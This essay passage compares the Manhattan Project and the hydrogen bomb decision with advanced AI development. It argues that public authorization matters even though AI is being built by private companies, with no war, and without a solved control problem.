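The government started the Manhattan Project and paid for all of it. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Advanced AI, by contrast, is being built by private companies that nobody had to authorize. Because these companies advertise, their existence is more public, but private development allows another kind of secrecy. *Many Faces of Secrecy* describes how governments that hire contractors quietly exempt whole areas of decision-making from public scrutiny without classifying anything. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that the argument that countries are in an arms race makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic.

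Officials in the 1940s faced a few large decisions about the bomb, such as whether to build it and whether to use it. An AGI could design drugs, write software, break into computers and advise generals, so a single vote could not cover everything a government might do with it. Congress would need to renew its permission regularly, as the President had to renew his for producing bombs under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The range of uses also weakens the case for total secrecy, because a government that hid the system would forgo most of the benefits.

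The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Some people expect the first country with superintelligence to keep its lead indefinitely. If they are right, ratification after the fact would be worthless, because voters could not change course and other countries could not catch up. If the lead proved temporary, it would be worth less and pursuing it would be more dangerous. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that a state openly seeking such a monopoly would invite sabotage by its rivals, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). That might lead a government to seek the monopoly in secret, but a rival that uncovered the program would have even more reason to be alarmed.

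In 1942 the physicists knew what a successful bomb would do, and a finished bomb would not act on its own. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system much more capable than people will do what they intend. The Manhattan Project faced one comparable question. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and kill everyone. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found that this could not happen in practice, and later calculations agreed. A few physicists could settle this question in secret, though it concerned the whole world, because they understood the reactions involved. No similar calculation exists for AGI, so outsiders have much more reason to ask who is checking the work.

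### What the differences leave standing

People who accept all five differences can still learn from the 1940s about authorization, because who may put others at risk does not depend on how the technology works or who pays for it. ZNetwork's opinion piece *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* makes a related argument, calling the project a warning and not a blueprint.

Most of the differences strengthen the argument for asking permission. Without a war there is more time to ask, and because the control problem is unsolved, those asked would be approving a risk that nobody can estimate well. The public already knows that companies are trying to build AGI, so a government that admitted to its own project would reveal much less than Roosevelt would have.

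The American hydrogen bomb is a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project. The United States was at peace with its rival, experts disagreed about whether the weapon would work and whether anyone should build it, and the public learned of the question before Truman decided. Lilienthal and the General Advisory Committee wanted the government to tell the public more, while other advisers preferred secrecy. Truman ordered them all to keep quiet, and the public did not hear their arguments in time to weigh them.

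Private ownership is the one difference that seriously weakens the lesson. If AGI emerges gradually from the work of several companies, there may be no moment when anyone authorizes it, just as no legislature voted on whether the world should have electricity. Congress could still regulate the companies, but the work would already be under way. In a government-led project, an official would have to sign an order and ask for money, and Congress could refuse to pay until it knew what the money was for.
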